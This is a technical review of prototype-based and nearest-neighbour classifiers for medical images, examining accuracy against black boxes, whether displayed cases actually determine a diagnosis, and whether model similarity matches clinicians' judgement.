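In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues (2025) trained a ProtoPNet to tell benign from cancerous lesions in digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-ray images from several angles into a stack of slices. Its AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.64 for an ordinary network trained on the same data. The one earlier study of this task that they found had reached 0.85 with an ordinary network, but on a private dataset. Comparing the ProtoPNet only with that earlier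 result would misleadingly suggest that prototypes greatly lower the AUC.

### What a fair comparison requires

A fair test changes only the case-based part of the classifier and keeps the encoder, training images, image resolution and tuning effort the same. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026), a paper on images of the digestive tract, compares its prototypes only with classifiers that use the same frozen encoder, whose weights no longer change. Most prototype networks retrain the encoder together with the prototypes, so a comparison with them would mix the effect of the encoder with that of the prototypes.

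*Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) reports results for a fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard network, but does not use them to test its claim about encoder architecture, because that network also differs from the others in the scale, subject matter and objective of its training. The control is instead a frozen ResNet-50 whose training objective is closely related to that of the other networks.

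The data also have to be split by patient, so that a nearest-neighbour classifier can't label a test image correctly just by matching it to an earlier scan of the same person.

Accuracy alone is too coarse a measure, because it counts missed cancers and false alarms alike. A clinic needs to know the sensitivity (the share of diseased patients found) and the specificity (the share of healthy people cleared). The AUC is also useful, but it depends on who is in the test sample. Rudin and colleagues mention a model for in vitro fertilisation whose AUC looked high because the sample included many obvious cases. A classifier should also be well calibrated, so that about 80% of patients given an 80% probability of cancer have it. It should pass these tests on images from another hospital too.

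Small test sets can make unequal classifiers look equal. Suppose that for 10% of patients exactly one of two classifiers is right. If their accuracies are close, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them is about

$$1.96\sqrt{0.10/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of test patients. With 100 patients the margin is 6 points either way. Narrowing it to 2 points takes about 960.

### Does an interpretable model have to be less accurate?

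Rudin and colleagues deny that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, partly because of how people develop models in practice. A developer who can follow a model's reasoning is more likely to notice faulty data, correct them and train a better model, a benefit that benchmarks with fixed data do not measure.

Rudin and colleagues also argue that many problems have a large "Rashomon set", meaning many different models that come close to the lowest possible error. The larger this set is, the more likely it is to include an interpretable model. The supporting evidence is strongest for tables of named variables such as age and medical history, where simple models often do as well as complicated ones. For images, they accept that neural networks have an advantage, but they point to several interpretable networks that did not lose accuracy. They concede that very small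 models nearly always lose some accuracy, which is relevant to prototype networks because a network that must decide from a handful of prototypes is in some ways a very small model.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) describes building truly interpretable models that match black-box accuracy as an unresolved challenge, and observes that black boxes typically do better on images.

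One theoretical reason to expect this is that the prototype layer can discard information useful for diagnosis. In a two-class ProtoPNet with ten prototypes per class, the encoder may produce 49 cells of 128 numbers each, or 6,272 numbers in all. The prototype layer reduces these to 20 similarity scores, which alone determine the diagnosis. Two lesions with the same scores therefore get the same diagnosis, even if the encoder's vectors differ in a way that would reveal which one is cancer. More generally, a constraint only removes options, so the best constrained model can't fit the training data better than the best unconstrained one.

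When training images are few, a constraint can stop a network from learning patterns that occur in them only by chance, so it may improve accuracy on new patients even if the network fits the training data less closely. Ordinary networks also discard information, since they end with one total per class. In the bird experiment, ProtoPNet decided from 2,000 similarity scores, while an ordinary ResNet34 decides from 512 features, so the prototype layer was not the tighter bottleneck. The theory therefore can't predict whether a particular classifier will lose accuracy, or how much.

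### Results with and without reference cases

Chen and colleagues trained six standard networks on the same cropped bird photographs, with and without ProtoPNet's prototypes. Prototypes raised accuracy for the two oldest networks by 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points and lowered it for the other four by 0.3 to 3.5 points. The best network without prototypes scored 82.3% and the best with them scored 80.2%, so a developer who could choose any of the networks would have lost about two points by using prototypes.

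Summing the outputs of three ProtoPNets raised the accuracy to 84.8%, close to that of some of the best black boxes of the time. However, combining three ordinary networks would probably also have raised their accuracy, and the combined ProtoPNet has 30 prototypes per species for a reader to inspect.

More recent designs do better. *OPAL* (2026) reports that its prototypes matched or beat the ordinary version of the same network in 39 of 45 tests, with an average gain of 2.9 points. The tests covered nine networks and five non-medical image collections with categories that are hard to tell apart.

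The table gives results from these experiments and from three medical ones. Balanced accuracy is the fraction of each class that a model classifies correctly, averaged over all classes.

| Source | Images | Encoder | Measure | With cases | Without | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 200 bird species | VGG19 | Accuracy | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | 200 bird species | ResNet152 | Accuracy | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
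| *OPAL* | Five non-medical collections | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Accuracy | 90.3% | 88.8% | +1.6 |
| Gallée and colleagues | Lung nodules | Capsule network | Malignancy within one point | 93.0% | 93.7% | −0.7 |
| *PiPViT* | Four retinal datasets | Vision transformer | Balanced accuracy | 88.8% | 85.9% | +2.9 |
| Berti and colleagues | Breast tomosynthesis | ResNet18 | Balanced accuracy | 70% | 64% | +6 |

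The lung nodule result is a poor measure of how much accuracy is lost by deciding by cases, because the prototypes in Proto-Caps determine the attribute values and not the malignancy score. Attribute accuracy is a better measure, and it was on average 1.5 and 1.7 points higher in the two versions that did not use prototypes for their predictions.

In the retinal experiment, PiPViT had advantages over the plain vision transformer that were unrelated to prototypes. Its input images were 384 pixels across instead of 224, and it had extra training on the unlabelled scans. ProtoPFormer, another prototype network built on a vision transformer, apparently had neither advantage and still beat the plain one by 4.1 points. However, PiPViT's AUC was slightly lower than the plain transformer's, at 0.978 against 0.986.

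The plain transformer was also a weak baseline. An ordinary ResNet50 had a balanced accuracy of 89.6%, and a Swin transformer, also a black box, had the highest at 91.6%. The comparison with the plain transformer is useful to a researcher studying how prototypes affect a vision transformer, but a hospital would want to know how PiPViT compares with the best software available. PiPViT scored 2.8 points below the Swin transformer, and the original ProtoPNet, at 81.1%, scored more than ten points below it.

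### The tomosynthesis system

Berti and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison. They divided the data by patient, tuned both networks with a systematic search and reported the same measures for each. ProtoPNet did better on all of them, with a sensitivity of 0.67 against 0.58 and a specificity of 0.74 against 0.72.

The lead is uncertain because the dataset is small. The public collection had only 200 suitable scans, from 101 patients. Berti and colleagues took seven slices through each benign lesion and nine through each cancer, so the 358 test images come from 46 lesions, 18 of them cancers. The difference in sensitivity amounts to fewer than two cancers. If one network was right and the other wrong on a fifth of the lesions, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is about 13 percentage points either way.

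ProtoPNet also did much better on the validation images used to tune it (AUC 0.81) than on the test images (0.66). A study that reported only the validation result would have greatly overstated the model's accuracy.

The program's graded scores are a poor guide to how confident a doctor should be, because they ranked the lesions slightly worse than its own yes-or-no answers did. The yes-or-no answers alone would have given an AUC of about 0.70, the average of the program's sensitivity and specificity.

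The system also needs a separate black-box detector to find the lesions. Berti and colleagues tried two versions of YOLO, a widely used object detector, and a combination of both. The combination found 76% of the marked lesions, but only 31% of its detections were correct. YOLOv8 alone found 62%, with 61% of its detections correct. Two radiologists reviewed the false alarms and recognised many as real findings, such as cysts or lesions that nobody had marked. Counting these as correct raised the combination's detection rate to 80% and the share of its detections that were correct to 58%.

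The researchers tested ProtoPNet on lesions they had cropped using the radiologists' marks, so the results exclude the detector's errors. If the detector finds 76% of the cancers and ProtoPNet recognises 67% of those, the complete system would identify about half of all cancers.

### Differences among case-based classifiers

Berti and colleagues describe IAIA-BL, the mammogram classifier, as equal or superior to traditional black boxes. But IAIA-BL also learned from a radiologist's marks, so a fair comparison would require a black box with access to the same marks.

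Huy and colleagues compared their concept-based model only with other interpretable models, so their results don't measure the gap to black boxes. They do show how much performance can vary with the design. On skin images, ProtoPNet had an F1 score of 38.5 out of 100, averaged over the classes, while the concept-based model had 71.5. On one set of chest X-rays, ProtoPNet scored 89.3 with either 600 or 1,500 prototypes and 94.1 with 3,000. So a poor result for one prototype network is weak evidence that classifying by cases lowers accuracy in general. Adding prototypes can raise the score, but it also makes the model harder to inspect.

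### Nearest neighbours on a frozen encoder

Prototype networks usually change both the encoder and the final decision step. To measure how deciding by cases affects accuracy on its own, a researcher can freeze the encoder and classify the same latent vectors twice, once with a nearest-neighbour vote and once with a linear layer trained on the labels. Any difference in accuracy then comes from the decision step.

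In *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Histopathology Foundation Models for Kidney Digital Pathology Images*, Kasireddy, La Rosa and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to 11 frozen encoders that other groups had trained on large collections of tissue images. The tasks included recognising scarred glomeruli (the kidney's filters), inflammation and narrowed arteries. *THUNDER* (2025), another benchmark for tissue images, scores both linear classifiers and the retrieval of similar images, but it measures calibration only for the linear classifiers. Calibration matters for retrieval too, because a radiologist who sees a 5–2 vote is likely to read it as a probability.

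For general images, *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) found that a neighbour vote on frozen encoders matched the accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a standard supervised network, but was less accurate than two stronger networks. Because those networks use different encoders, the result shows that voting can be competitive, but not how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using it instead of a trained classifier on the same encoder.

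Classifying by similarity could reduce accuracy because anatomy unrelated to the diagnosis also affects the distance between images, whereas a linear layer can rely on the relevant features alone. Suppose one number in the latent vector measures a lesion, and 100 others describe the rest of the anatomy. Patients with the lesion differ from healthy people by 3 in the first number, and any two people differ by about 1 in each of the others. The squared distance is then about 100 between two patients with the lesion and 109 between a patient and a healthy person. Chance differences in anatomy shift these distances by about 14 in either direction (one standard deviation, if the differences are normally distributed), so a healthy person with similar anatomy can easily be closer to a patient than another patient is.

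In other situations, the vote is more accurate. If an organ is abnormal when too small or too large, and the latent vector records only its size, no single cut-off separates healthy from diseased. The nearest neighbours of a very small organ would be other very small ones, so the vote would be right. A linear layer can match this only if the encoder supplies other features that separate the two groups.

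### When the gap closes

The size of the archive matters because voting relies on the neighbours being similar to the patient. In an unlimited archive, every neighbour would be practically identical to the patient. If 90% of such people had the disease, the best possible classifier would always answer "disease" and be wrong 10% of the time. Using a single neighbour's diagnosis would give the wrong answer whenever it differed from the patient's, which would happen in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. A majority vote of seven neighbours would be wrong only 10.2% of the time. Voting is therefore almost as accurate as the best possible classifier when the archive is large enough, but in a small archive the seventh neighbour may be quite unlike the patient.

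Rare classes are a problem, but a large number of classes need not be, as the results for 200 bird species suggest. The artery images that Kasireddy and colleagues used show 133 mildly narrowed arteries, 52 moderately narrowed and 25 severely narrowed. Suppose a new artery lies in a part of the latent space that holds 20% of the severe examples and 5% of the mild ones. The higher share of severe examples suggests severe narrowing, but the region contains five severe examples and about seven mild ones, so "mild" is likely to win the vote. Developers often train linear layers with extra weight on rare classes, and they can weight the votes in the same way. A comparison is unfair if it weights rare classes for only one of the two methods.

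Kasireddy and colleagues found that the frozen encoders did moderately to very well on coarse changes in the kidney and consistently worse on fine structures. If an encoder discards a detail, neither a neighbour vote nor a linear layer can recover it, whereas a black box trained end to end can adapt its encoder to keep it. A neighbour vote might therefore be as accurate as a linear layer on the same encoder but less accurate than the best black box. The gap is likely to be largest for diseases with small signs, though retraining the encoder for the task, as many prototype networks do, can reduce it.

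Performance at a new hospital is the least certain. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) warns that good results with linear layers on carefully selected benchmarks may overstate how well frozen encoders perform on more varied clinical images. The closest test among the prototype networks is the retinal experiment, in which one of the four datasets took its test scans from different clinical studies than its training scans. PiP-Net, the prototype network on which PiPViT builds, did well on the three public datasets but much worse on this one. *PiPViT* attributes the drop to PiP-Net's very small prototypes and reports that its own features generalised better. The Swin transformer was still the most accurate classifier overall, so choosing a prototype network for its explanations would have meant a somewhat higher error rate.

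## Whether the displayed cases determine the decision

A classifier can be as accurate as a black box and still display cases that had little effect on its output. Displayed cases are faithful if they show what determined the output. They may be unfaithful because the calculation didn't use them, or because they contributed too little to decide the result. If they contributed too little, the classifier could display the same cases for another patient's image and give the opposite diagnosis.

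To check for the first fault, one can remove a case from the archive or change its label, then run the classifier again. If this could never change the output, the case is only an illustration. To check for the second fault, one has to look for an image that produces the same display but a different output, or prove that none exists.

### Votes, sums and illustrations

In a nearest-neighbour vote, the labels of the K neighbours fully determine the output. If a scan has five neighbours with Alzheimer's disease and two healthy ones, relabelling two of the five as healthy changes the diagnosis. Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Keep the Faith* that the neighbours explain what contributed to the prediction, but not how the network transformed the image so that these cases came out nearest.

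A prototype network such as ProtoPNet computes its output from a weighted sum over all its prototypes, including those the reader doesn't see. The bird classifier has 2,000 prototypes, so a display of ten leaves out 1,990.

In post hoc retrieval, a separate search finds the cases, so deleting the entire archive would leave the diagnosis unchanged. The cases can still be informative if the search compares vectors from the layer just before the output. Suppose the network computes a score $w\cdot h$ from the patient's vector $h$ and outputs "disease" when the score is above zero. For a retrieved case with vector $h'$,

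$$|w\cdot h-w\cdot h'|\le\|w\|\,\|h-h'\| .$$

If $\|w\|=2$ and the patient's score is 3, the network would also output "disease" for any case less than 1.5 away. The radiologist therefore learns how the network would classify the old scan, but the old patient's recorded diagnosis influenced the new one only through training, if at all.

Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers on part prototypes, write that post hoc methods only approximate a model's predictions and never become perfectly faithful. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, describe a method that is an exception in at least one respect. An ordinary network can compute the score for a class by multiplying each patch vector by a class vector $v$ and averaging the results. Tan and colleagues split $v$ into a few prototypes,

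$$v=p_1+p_2+\dots+p_k ,$$

so the class score becomes an exact sum of $k$ parts. They first look for components that recur in the patch vectors of the class. These don't quite add up to $v$, so the program distributes the remainder among them. The network's outputs, and therefore its accuracy, stay the same.

However, a vector can be split in many ways that add up exactly. For example, (4, 2) equals both (3, 0) + (1, 2) and (2, 2) + (2, 0), and nothing in the original network gives a reason to prefer either. Tan and colleagues narrow the choice by keeping each prototype's heatmap close to that of the component it started from. An exact sum therefore accounts for the whole score, but it doesn't establish that the network computed the score from those parts. ProtoPNet, by contrast, does compare the image with each of its prototypes.

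### Seven voters, three on the screen

Suppose that the Alzheimer's classifier of Ijishakin and colleagues, which displays only the closest three of its seven voters, finds these neighbours for a patient's scan:

| Rank | Cosine similarity | Diagnosis | On the screen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | Healthy | Yes |
| 2 | 0.96 | Healthy | Yes |
| 3 | 0.95 | Healthy | Yes |
| 4 | 0.90 | Alzheimer's | No |
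| 5 | 0.89 | Alzheimer's | No |
| 6 | 0.89 | Alzheimer's | No |
| 7 | 0.88 | Alzheimer's | No |

The classifier outputs Alzheimer's disease by four votes to three, but the radiologist sees only the three most similar scans, all of healthy brains. The display is accurate, since these scans are the most similar and all counted in the vote, but it is misleading because all three counted against the diagnosis they accompany.

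This exact pattern should be rare. If a neighbour's rank were unrelated to its label, the three neighbours from the losing class would rank as the top three in 1 of every 35 votes that split four to three. At least two of the three displayed scans would come from the losing class in 13 of 35 such votes, or 37%. In 4 of 35, all three would come from the winning class, and the vote would look unanimous even though changing one neighbour's label would have reversed it. That is probably the more dangerous error, because nothing on the screen would prompt the radiologist to look further.

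In a vote among seven cases, displaying four with the same label is enough to establish the decision, but displaying only three never is. Even four such cases don't show how close the vote was, because the display would look the same for 4–3 and 7–0.

### The same prototypes, different predictions

In a prototype network, it is harder to tell which cases would be enough. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, demonstrate the problem with an invented classifier for two species of penguin. It has five prototypes, and each class total is a weighted sum of their scores:

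| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score, image A | Score, image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Image A gets 47 points for emperor penguin and 115 for royal penguin. Image B gets 137 for emperor and the same 115 for royal. If the program displays only the highest-scoring prototype, it gives both images the same explanation, a royal beak with a score of 8, although the network classifies image B as an emperor.

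As a remedy, Soria and colleagues propose an abductive latent explanation. This is a set of facts about the image's latent representation that guarantees the same class for every image that shares them. In the simplest version, the program adds prototypes to the explanation in order of their scores until no possible values for the rest could change the result.

For image A, the royal beak score alone does not guarantee the output. The other four scores could lie anywhere from 0 to 8, and in the worst case emperor would win by 96 points. The second-highest score, 3 for the emperor neck patch, limits the remaining scores to at most 3. Emperor can then get at most 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 points, while royal gets at least 80 + 15 = 95, if the black-and-white prototype also scores 3. Lowering that prototype's score would increase royal's lead. The two prototypes together therefore guarantee the output,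 the second by limiting the evidence for emperor.

### How many facts are enough

Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on seven collections of photographs and handwritten digits. The ten highest-scoring prototypes usually weren't enough to guarantee the output. On average, the simplest version needed 9 prototypes to guarantee it for digits, 25 for car models, 78 for pet breeds and 239 for bird species.

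They conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations for these models are misleading, which goes somewhat beyond what the averages support. Correctly classified cars needed 12 prototypes on average, so ten may well have been enough for many. The guarantee also has to cover every combination of scores within the limits, including those that no real photograph would produce. The large sets show that the output could differ even with the same displayed prototypes, but not how often this happens with real images.

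A second version uses the distances between prototypes. If a patch is at a distance of 1 from prototype A, and A is at a distance of 5 from prototype B, the patch's distance from B must be between 4 and 6. Under ProtoPNet's formula, the patch's similarity to B then can't exceed $\log(17/16)\approx0.06$. One known distance can limit many unknown scores in this way. A third version treats each known distance as the radius of a sphere around a prototype and computes where the spheres can intersect. In both versions, the program adds facts until they guarantee the output, then removes any that aren't needed for the guarantee.

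For correctly classified images in CIFAR10, about seven known distances were enough on average to determine the decision, compared with 37 prototypes in the simplest version. Correctly classified birds required 671 distances. Wrong outputs generally required larger sets, so an unusually large set could serve as a warning that the output may be wrong. Misclassified birds required all 98,000 distances between the 2,000 prototypes and the 49 cells of the grid, and misclassified cars required 141 prototypes in the simplest version.

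Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extended the method to networks that use other measures of similarity. For bird species, the simplest version gave these results:

| Network | Accuracy | Average number of prototypes needed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 |
| Network with Gaussian prototypes | 81.4% | 95 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 |

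PIP-Net needs few prototypes partly because its similarity scores for any one patch add up to 1, so a patch that matches one prototype with a score of 0.9 leaves at most 0.1 for all the others. It also helps that training pushes most of its class weights to zero and that none can be negative. But the number of prototypes varies widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 38. The versions based on distances are also slow, and they exceeded the time limit on birds for the network with Gaussian prototypes and for TesNet, which uses cosine similarity.

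Neither paper includes tests on medical images. The sets should be smaller for a diagnosis with two possible outputs because there are fewer prototypes. With ten prototypes per class, the complete set has only 20 scores.

### Highlights in the wrong place

ProtoPNet enlarges a grid of scores to place a part prototype's box on the patient's image. A viewer will assume that the pixels inside the box produced the prototype's score, which is true only if each cell of the grid describes the part of the image beneath it.

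Wolf and colleagues give a counterexample using a two-layer network in which each layer shifts information down and to the right. A bright pixel in the top left corner of the image activates the bottom right cell of the grid, so the enlarged map highlights the wrong corner.

They call an explanation faithful only if it satisfies six formal conditions, and they prove that ProtoPNet's maps break at least three. One condition is that the pixel values add up to the change in the output that they explain. Others are that a pixel with no influence has a value of zero, and that a pixel with some influence has a nonzero value. ProtoPNet breaks this last condition when it keeps only the top 5% of pixels for its box. The class scores are less of a problem, because the network does compute them as a weighted sum.

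Wolf and colleagues took the training image behind each prototype, removed the pixels that a map ranked highest and recorded how much this increased the image's distance from the prototype. On chest X-rays of patients with pneumonia and healthy people, the distance increased by 0.0014 with ProtoPNet's maps and by 8.8 with maps based on Shapley values, which measure each pixel's contribution to the distance. The test somewhat favours Shapley values, since they are also defined by removing pixels, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a several-thousandfold difference.

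Almost all the prototypes' highlights on these X-rays fell on the background, so a clinician might reasonably conclude that the network had learned a shortcut from the edges of the images. But the Shapley maps marked parts of the lungs, along with the heart and spine. *Keep the Faith* thus illustrates a risk that *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) describes for ProtoPNet and a related network, ProtoTree. Their imprecise patches can make a model seem biased when it isn't. The reverse error is also possible, because a box can surround the lesion even when the score came from elsewhere in the image.

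*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) tested the boxes by altering only the pixels outside them, within a set limit, to reduce the prototype's score as much as possible. The score would not change if it depended only on the pixels inside the box. In a ProtoPNet trained on birds, it fell by 24% on average, and the network's accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 68.2%. TesNet's scores fell by only 3%.

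The 24% shows that the score depends partly on what lies outside the box. It does not estimate how much the surroundings normally contribute, because Sacha and colleagues searched for the most damaging changes. They tested only images of birds and cars, but Elhadri and colleagues also list misplaced highlights among the problems of part prototypes in medical applications.

### Bird prototypes taken from cars

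A display can also be faithful to the calculation yet give the viewer almost no information. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) manipulated a prototype network for bird species so that its prototypes came from photographs of cars. The network still classified birds with 85% accuracy. The car parts determined the output, because the network computed its scores from their latent vectors, but a viewer can't learn from a picture of a car what the network recognised in a bird.

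Baniecki and Biecek also manipulated a skin lesion classifier so that its explanations concealed why a diagnosis had changed from benign to malignant. Such manipulation requires access to the model or its training, so it is weak evidence of how often networks go wrong without it. But it undermines the argument that built-in explanations are trustworthy simply because they are part of the calculation. The fault is obvious when the prototypes are cars and the whole photographs are shown, but Baniecki and Biecek warn that small patches can hide it. Even without manipulation, the network's measure of similarity may differ from a clinician's.

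### More complete displays

Wolf and colleagues propose replacing the enlarged grid with Shapley values. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that region is added, taken over every possible order of adding the image's regions. Suppose the score is 0 when neither of two regions is visible, 1 with only the first, 2 with only the second and 5 with both. The first region adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its value is 2. The second adds 2 or 4, so its value is 3, and the two values sum to the full score of 5. The exact calculation is impractical for thousands of pixels, so Wolf and colleagues use an approximation that needs only a few runs of the network.

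The resulting maps are harder to read because they often spread over much of the image, leaving no distinct patch to compare with the prototype. Wolf and colleagues accept this for the sake of accuracy and leave open how to make an explanation both faithful and easy to understand.

Another approach is to make the box more accurate by changing the network, for example by giving the encoder a smaller receptive field, as in the drusen detector. When Sacha and colleagues replaced their usual ResNet34 with VGG16, which has a narrower receptive field, changes outside the box reduced ProtoPNet's scores by 7% instead of 24%. Accuracy on the unaltered images also fell, from 76.4% to 71.0%, though the two networks differ in other ways.

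Sacha and colleagues got better results by changing how the network was trained. They covered random parts of the training images and penalised the network when hiding everything outside the highlighted region changed the prototype's scores. With ResNet34, this reduced the fall in the score to 1.7%, and accuracy stayed at 76.5%. The penalty made training take about 40% longer.

For a nearest-neighbour vote, the simplest remedy is to show all the neighbours. Seven brain slices fit on a screen, and in the earlier example the radiologist would see that the vote was four to three and that the closest scans were all healthy. The program could also give closer neighbours more weight. If each vote counts in proportion to $\exp(\mathrm{sim}/0.1)$, the three healthy neighbours hold 60% of the weight, so the output becomes "healthy" and the three displayed scans are enough to determine it. But such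 steep weighting makes the diagnosis depend on fewer cases, so a single unusual or mislabelled scan can more easily cause a wrong diagnosis.

A prototype network with 20 prototypes could likewise list every score with its weight. One with 2,000 could show the largest contributions to each leading class and the combined total of the rest. For penguin image A, the reader would see that the royal beak supplied 80 of royal's 115 points and that emperor scored 47. For image B, the reader would see the same beak beside a total of 137 for emperor, and would know that the beak had not determined the classification.

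## Whether the model and the clinician mean the same by similar

The third premise is that the model's similarity measure reflects the signs of disease that clinicians recognise. Even when the displayed cases determine the diagnosis, the encoder may have placed them near the patient's scan because the images came from the same scanner rather than because they show the same disease.

The premise fails when the network relies on a feature that a radiologist would reject or could not see, because she then can't check the match by looking. The network doesn't have to match scans exactly as a person would, since radiologists also disagree about which scans are alike and may overlook a real sign of disease that the network uses.

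### Early tests on bird photographs

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species. In photographs that the network classified correctly, they chose a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as the bird's head, and searched for noise that would make it match somewhere else, such as the stomach. The noise changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice. In a sample of 200 photographs, they moved at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5% of images with one encoder and 93.0% with another.

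Such noise doesn't arise by accident, so this result is little evidence of how often ordinary images mislead. A second experiment is closer to what can happen in a hospital. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved all their photographs as heavily compressed JPEG files, which leaves faint blocks and smears. A network trained on this collection classified 80% of similarly prepared test photographs correctly, but only 45% when the test photographs were all uncompressed. The two tests differed only in the photographs of the 100 compressed species, so if every species has about the same number of test photographs, accuracy on those species fell by about 71 percentage points.

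Viewers could not have learned this from the prototypes. They would have seen a wing beside a similar wing, with a high score. Without the compression, the same two wings still looked alike to a person, but the score dropped sharply. The same problem could arise in a medical collection if its diseased and healthy scans came from hospitals that store images differently. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that noise in MR and ultrasound images can have a similar effect, but they did not test this.

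They reduced the problem by compressing a random half of the training photographs, whatever the species. The scores became steadier, and accuracy on uncompressed photographs was 76% to 78%, about the same as for networks trained on the original collection. This remedy is easy to apply, but a developer has to know about the cue first. To protect against the crafted noise, they trained the networks on deliberately disturbed images. This cut the attack's success rate to 34% and 27% for the two encoders, but it also lowered accuracy from 76% and 80% to 56% and 59%.

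A developer who doesn't know which cue to look for can try several. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, altered photographs in five ways, changing the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture. For each alteration they computed

$$\phi=g-\hat g ,$$

where $g$ is the similarity between a prototype and the matched patch, and $\hat g$ is the similarity after the alteration. If a score of 4.0 falls to 3.8 when the hue changes and to 1.5 when the texture disappears, the match depends mostly on texture.

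They described a prototype in general by averaging $\phi$ over the training images, weighting each image by its original score. The weights matter because most images don't contain the part in question. Suppose one image's score falls from 4 to 2 and nine others stay at 0.1. The plain average of $\phi$ is 0.2, which makes the characteristic look unimportant, while the weighted average is 1.6.

Some results would surprise a viewer. One prototype showed a bird's red eye, but hue mattered little to the match, and the prototype also matched black-eyed birds with similar light and dark stripes around the eye. Another showed red webbed feet, but the match depended on the red color rather than the webbing. Nauta and colleagues had no independent record of what the network used, so they checked such cases by looking at other birds that matched the same prototype. The alterations overlap somewhat,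 since smoothing away texture can also soften an outline. CT and MR scans have no hue, so a developer would need other alterations for them, such as changes to noise or sharpness.

### Asking people to rate the matches

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) compared the networks' similarity scores with ratings by non-experts in birds recruited online, about 50 for each experiment. For ProtoTree, a network that checks prototypes one after another along a decision tree, the ratings and the scores were almost uncorrelated (0.06).

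The result for ProtoPNet is unclear. The rank correlations were −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in another. Kim and colleagues took a negative correlation as the sign of agreement, presumably because rank 1 meant the closest match. Neither correlation was statistically significant, but the published p-values of 0.49 and 0.12 are what one would get from only about ten data points, and a test that small could easily miss moderate agreement.

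Another part of the same experiment suggests that people and ProtoPNet agree to some extent. Participants saw the matches for four species, without the names, and had to choose the correct one. When the network was right, they chose correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the matches for the correct species must have looked somewhat more convincing than the others. With ProtoTree, participants chose correctly only 33.8% of the time.

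*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticizes *HIVE*'s questions, arguing that people's answers differ greatly when they have to rate a vague idea such as similarity on a fine-grained scale. That variation would lower the correlation even if people and the network broadly agreed. But a survey by Elhadri and colleagues, which covers newer designs in papers up to 2025, still describes the gap between human and computed similarity as an unresolved problem.

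### What radiologists thought of the prototypes

Bird photographs are an easy test case because almost anyone can notice when a model matches a head to a stomach. In the breast tomosynthesis study, Berti and colleagues asked two radiologists to rate ProtoPNet's prototypes and matches from 1 to 5.

| What they rated | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical relevance of five benign prototypes | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
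| Clinical relevance of five malignant prototypes | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Agreement with 22 matches | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.85 |
| Trust in 22 classifications, given the explanations | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2.55 |

The malignant prototypes did worst, even though a finding of cancer depends on them. The second radiologist gave none of them a score of 3 or more. One of the two radiologists said that parts of the explanations did not match the signs radiologists learn to read, and suggested that the computer probably reads a different greyscale.

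Her suggestion gives the network too much credit. A low rating can mean that a prototype shows something irrelevant, or that it shows a real sign unfamiliar to radiologists. The ratings alone can't distinguish the two, but this network missed a third of the cancers in the test images, so any unfamiliar sign it found was not very reliable. The low ratings are more likely due to the small number of training images. A radiologist's marks on those images, as in IAIA-BL, might have produced better prototypes. Two readers and ten prototypes are also too few to judge prototype networks in general.

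### Nodules with known attributes

Ratings depend on the rater, and real scans rarely come with a record of which features should have led to a match. Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems in *FunnyNodules* by drawing artificial lung nodules. Their program takes a score for each of six attributes and draws a grey shape that matches them, so the correct scores are known for every image. They trained Proto-Caps and a related model, HierViT, on 1,800 of these images. For each of 500 test images, they checked whether the prototype the model displayed had the right attribute score.

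| Attribute | HierViT | Proto-Caps |
|---|---|---|
| Roundness | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Spiculation | 99.8% | 91.5% |
| Sharpness of the edge | 88.0% | 94.5% |
| Size | 96.0% | 86.3% |
| Brightness | 100% | 99.5% |
| Internal structure | 96.4% | 97.9% |

For the first five attributes, a prototype counted as correct if its score was off by at most one point on a scale from 1 to 5. If all five scores were equally common, a model that always displayed a prototype with a score of 3 would be right 60% of the time. Both models did much better than that. The prototypes did show the attribute values given in their labels.

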